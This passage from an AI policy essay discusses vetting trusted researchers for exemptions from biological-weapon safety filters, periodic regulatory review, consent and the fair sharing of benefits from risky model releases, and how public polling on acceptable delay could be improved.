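Developers can't easily claim that vetting is impractical, because some already plan for it or do it. In a 2024 plan for stronger safeguards, Anthropic proposed judging partners by their trustworthiness and the "beneficial nature of their use-case". Its current policy includes exemptions from the filters for trusted users. Meta sees many potential benefits in giving trusted scientists access to chemical and biological abilities with fewer safeguards.

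Exemptions need checking. Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If one in a million of those exchanges had been an attempt to get dangerous help, 133 attempts would have gone unfiltered. An exemption for researchers should therefore cover named people and a stated project, require logging, and expire.

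Vetting also favors institutions with staff to handle the paperwork, so a small laboratory in a poor country may not be approved even if it is the only one working on a local disease. The developer could reduce this problem by deciding applications within a fixed time, allowing appeals, and publishing how many applicants it rejects from each country. If most rejected applicants are from a few countries, the estimate of 120 lives is probably too low, and those lives will be concentrated in the same countries.

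The last requirement is a review date, by which the regulator should have to make a fresh decision and publish its reasons. If the filter lapsed automatically without a decision, the developer would gain by delaying the review, and if it continued automatically, patients could lose out simply because no one acted. Six months would be a reasonable interval for a biology filter, since Anthropic already promises a risk report every three to six months and a new model can change both the risk and the benefits forgone.

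### Consent and who gets the benefits

Releasing a model can be unfair even if it saves more lives than it is expected to take, because some of the people who bear the risk may not share the benefit. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 820,000 expected deaths. The model would also save a million lives, but only in rich countries with a combined population of one billion.

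The release is worthwhile if judged by total lives, because it saves 180,000 more people than it kills. The billion people in rich countries benefit greatly, since each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. The other 7.2 billion face only the risk, which would kill 720,000 of them on average. Nobody has asked for their consent, and they would have every reason to refuse it.

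Suppose the developer and governments spread the same million saved lives evenly across the world. Everyone then has a 1 in 8,200 chance of being saved, which is higher than the 1 in 10,000 risk. The total hasn't changed, but the release is now in each person's interest, at least if they care only about their own survival. So a developer that relies on public benefits should say who will receive them and when. Anthropic's benefit report lists "AI's benefits are shared by everyone" as one of its five goals, but a goal isn't enough. A binding commitment to supply a treatment or a model at cost in poorer countries would be much better evidence.

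Nobody can collect individual consent from 8 billion people, and a rule that required it would let one person block every release. Elected governments usually decide on people's behalf instead. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that judgements about acceptable risk always involve values, so regulators and the people affected need a say in them. This also favors having government settle the trade-off first, though no single government can consent for people in other countries.

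Polls suggest that the public would accept some delay. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. But the question didn't mention deaths during the delay. It also combined safety with data security, which many people may want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

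Companies' own surveys don't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. But these people had already chosen to use the product, and asking what they hope for doesn't show what risk they would accept to get it.

A better poll would mention the possible deaths from both delay and release. It might ask whether people would support a one-year delay that leads to the deaths of 100,000 patients but lowers the chance of human extinction from 2% to 1%. Half the respondents could see the same choice described as a release that saves 100,000 patients and leaves the chance of extinction at 2%. If the two groups gave very different answers, ministers would have reason not to rely heavily on either. The pollsters should also report the answers of seriously ill people separately,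 so that the national average doesn't hide them.
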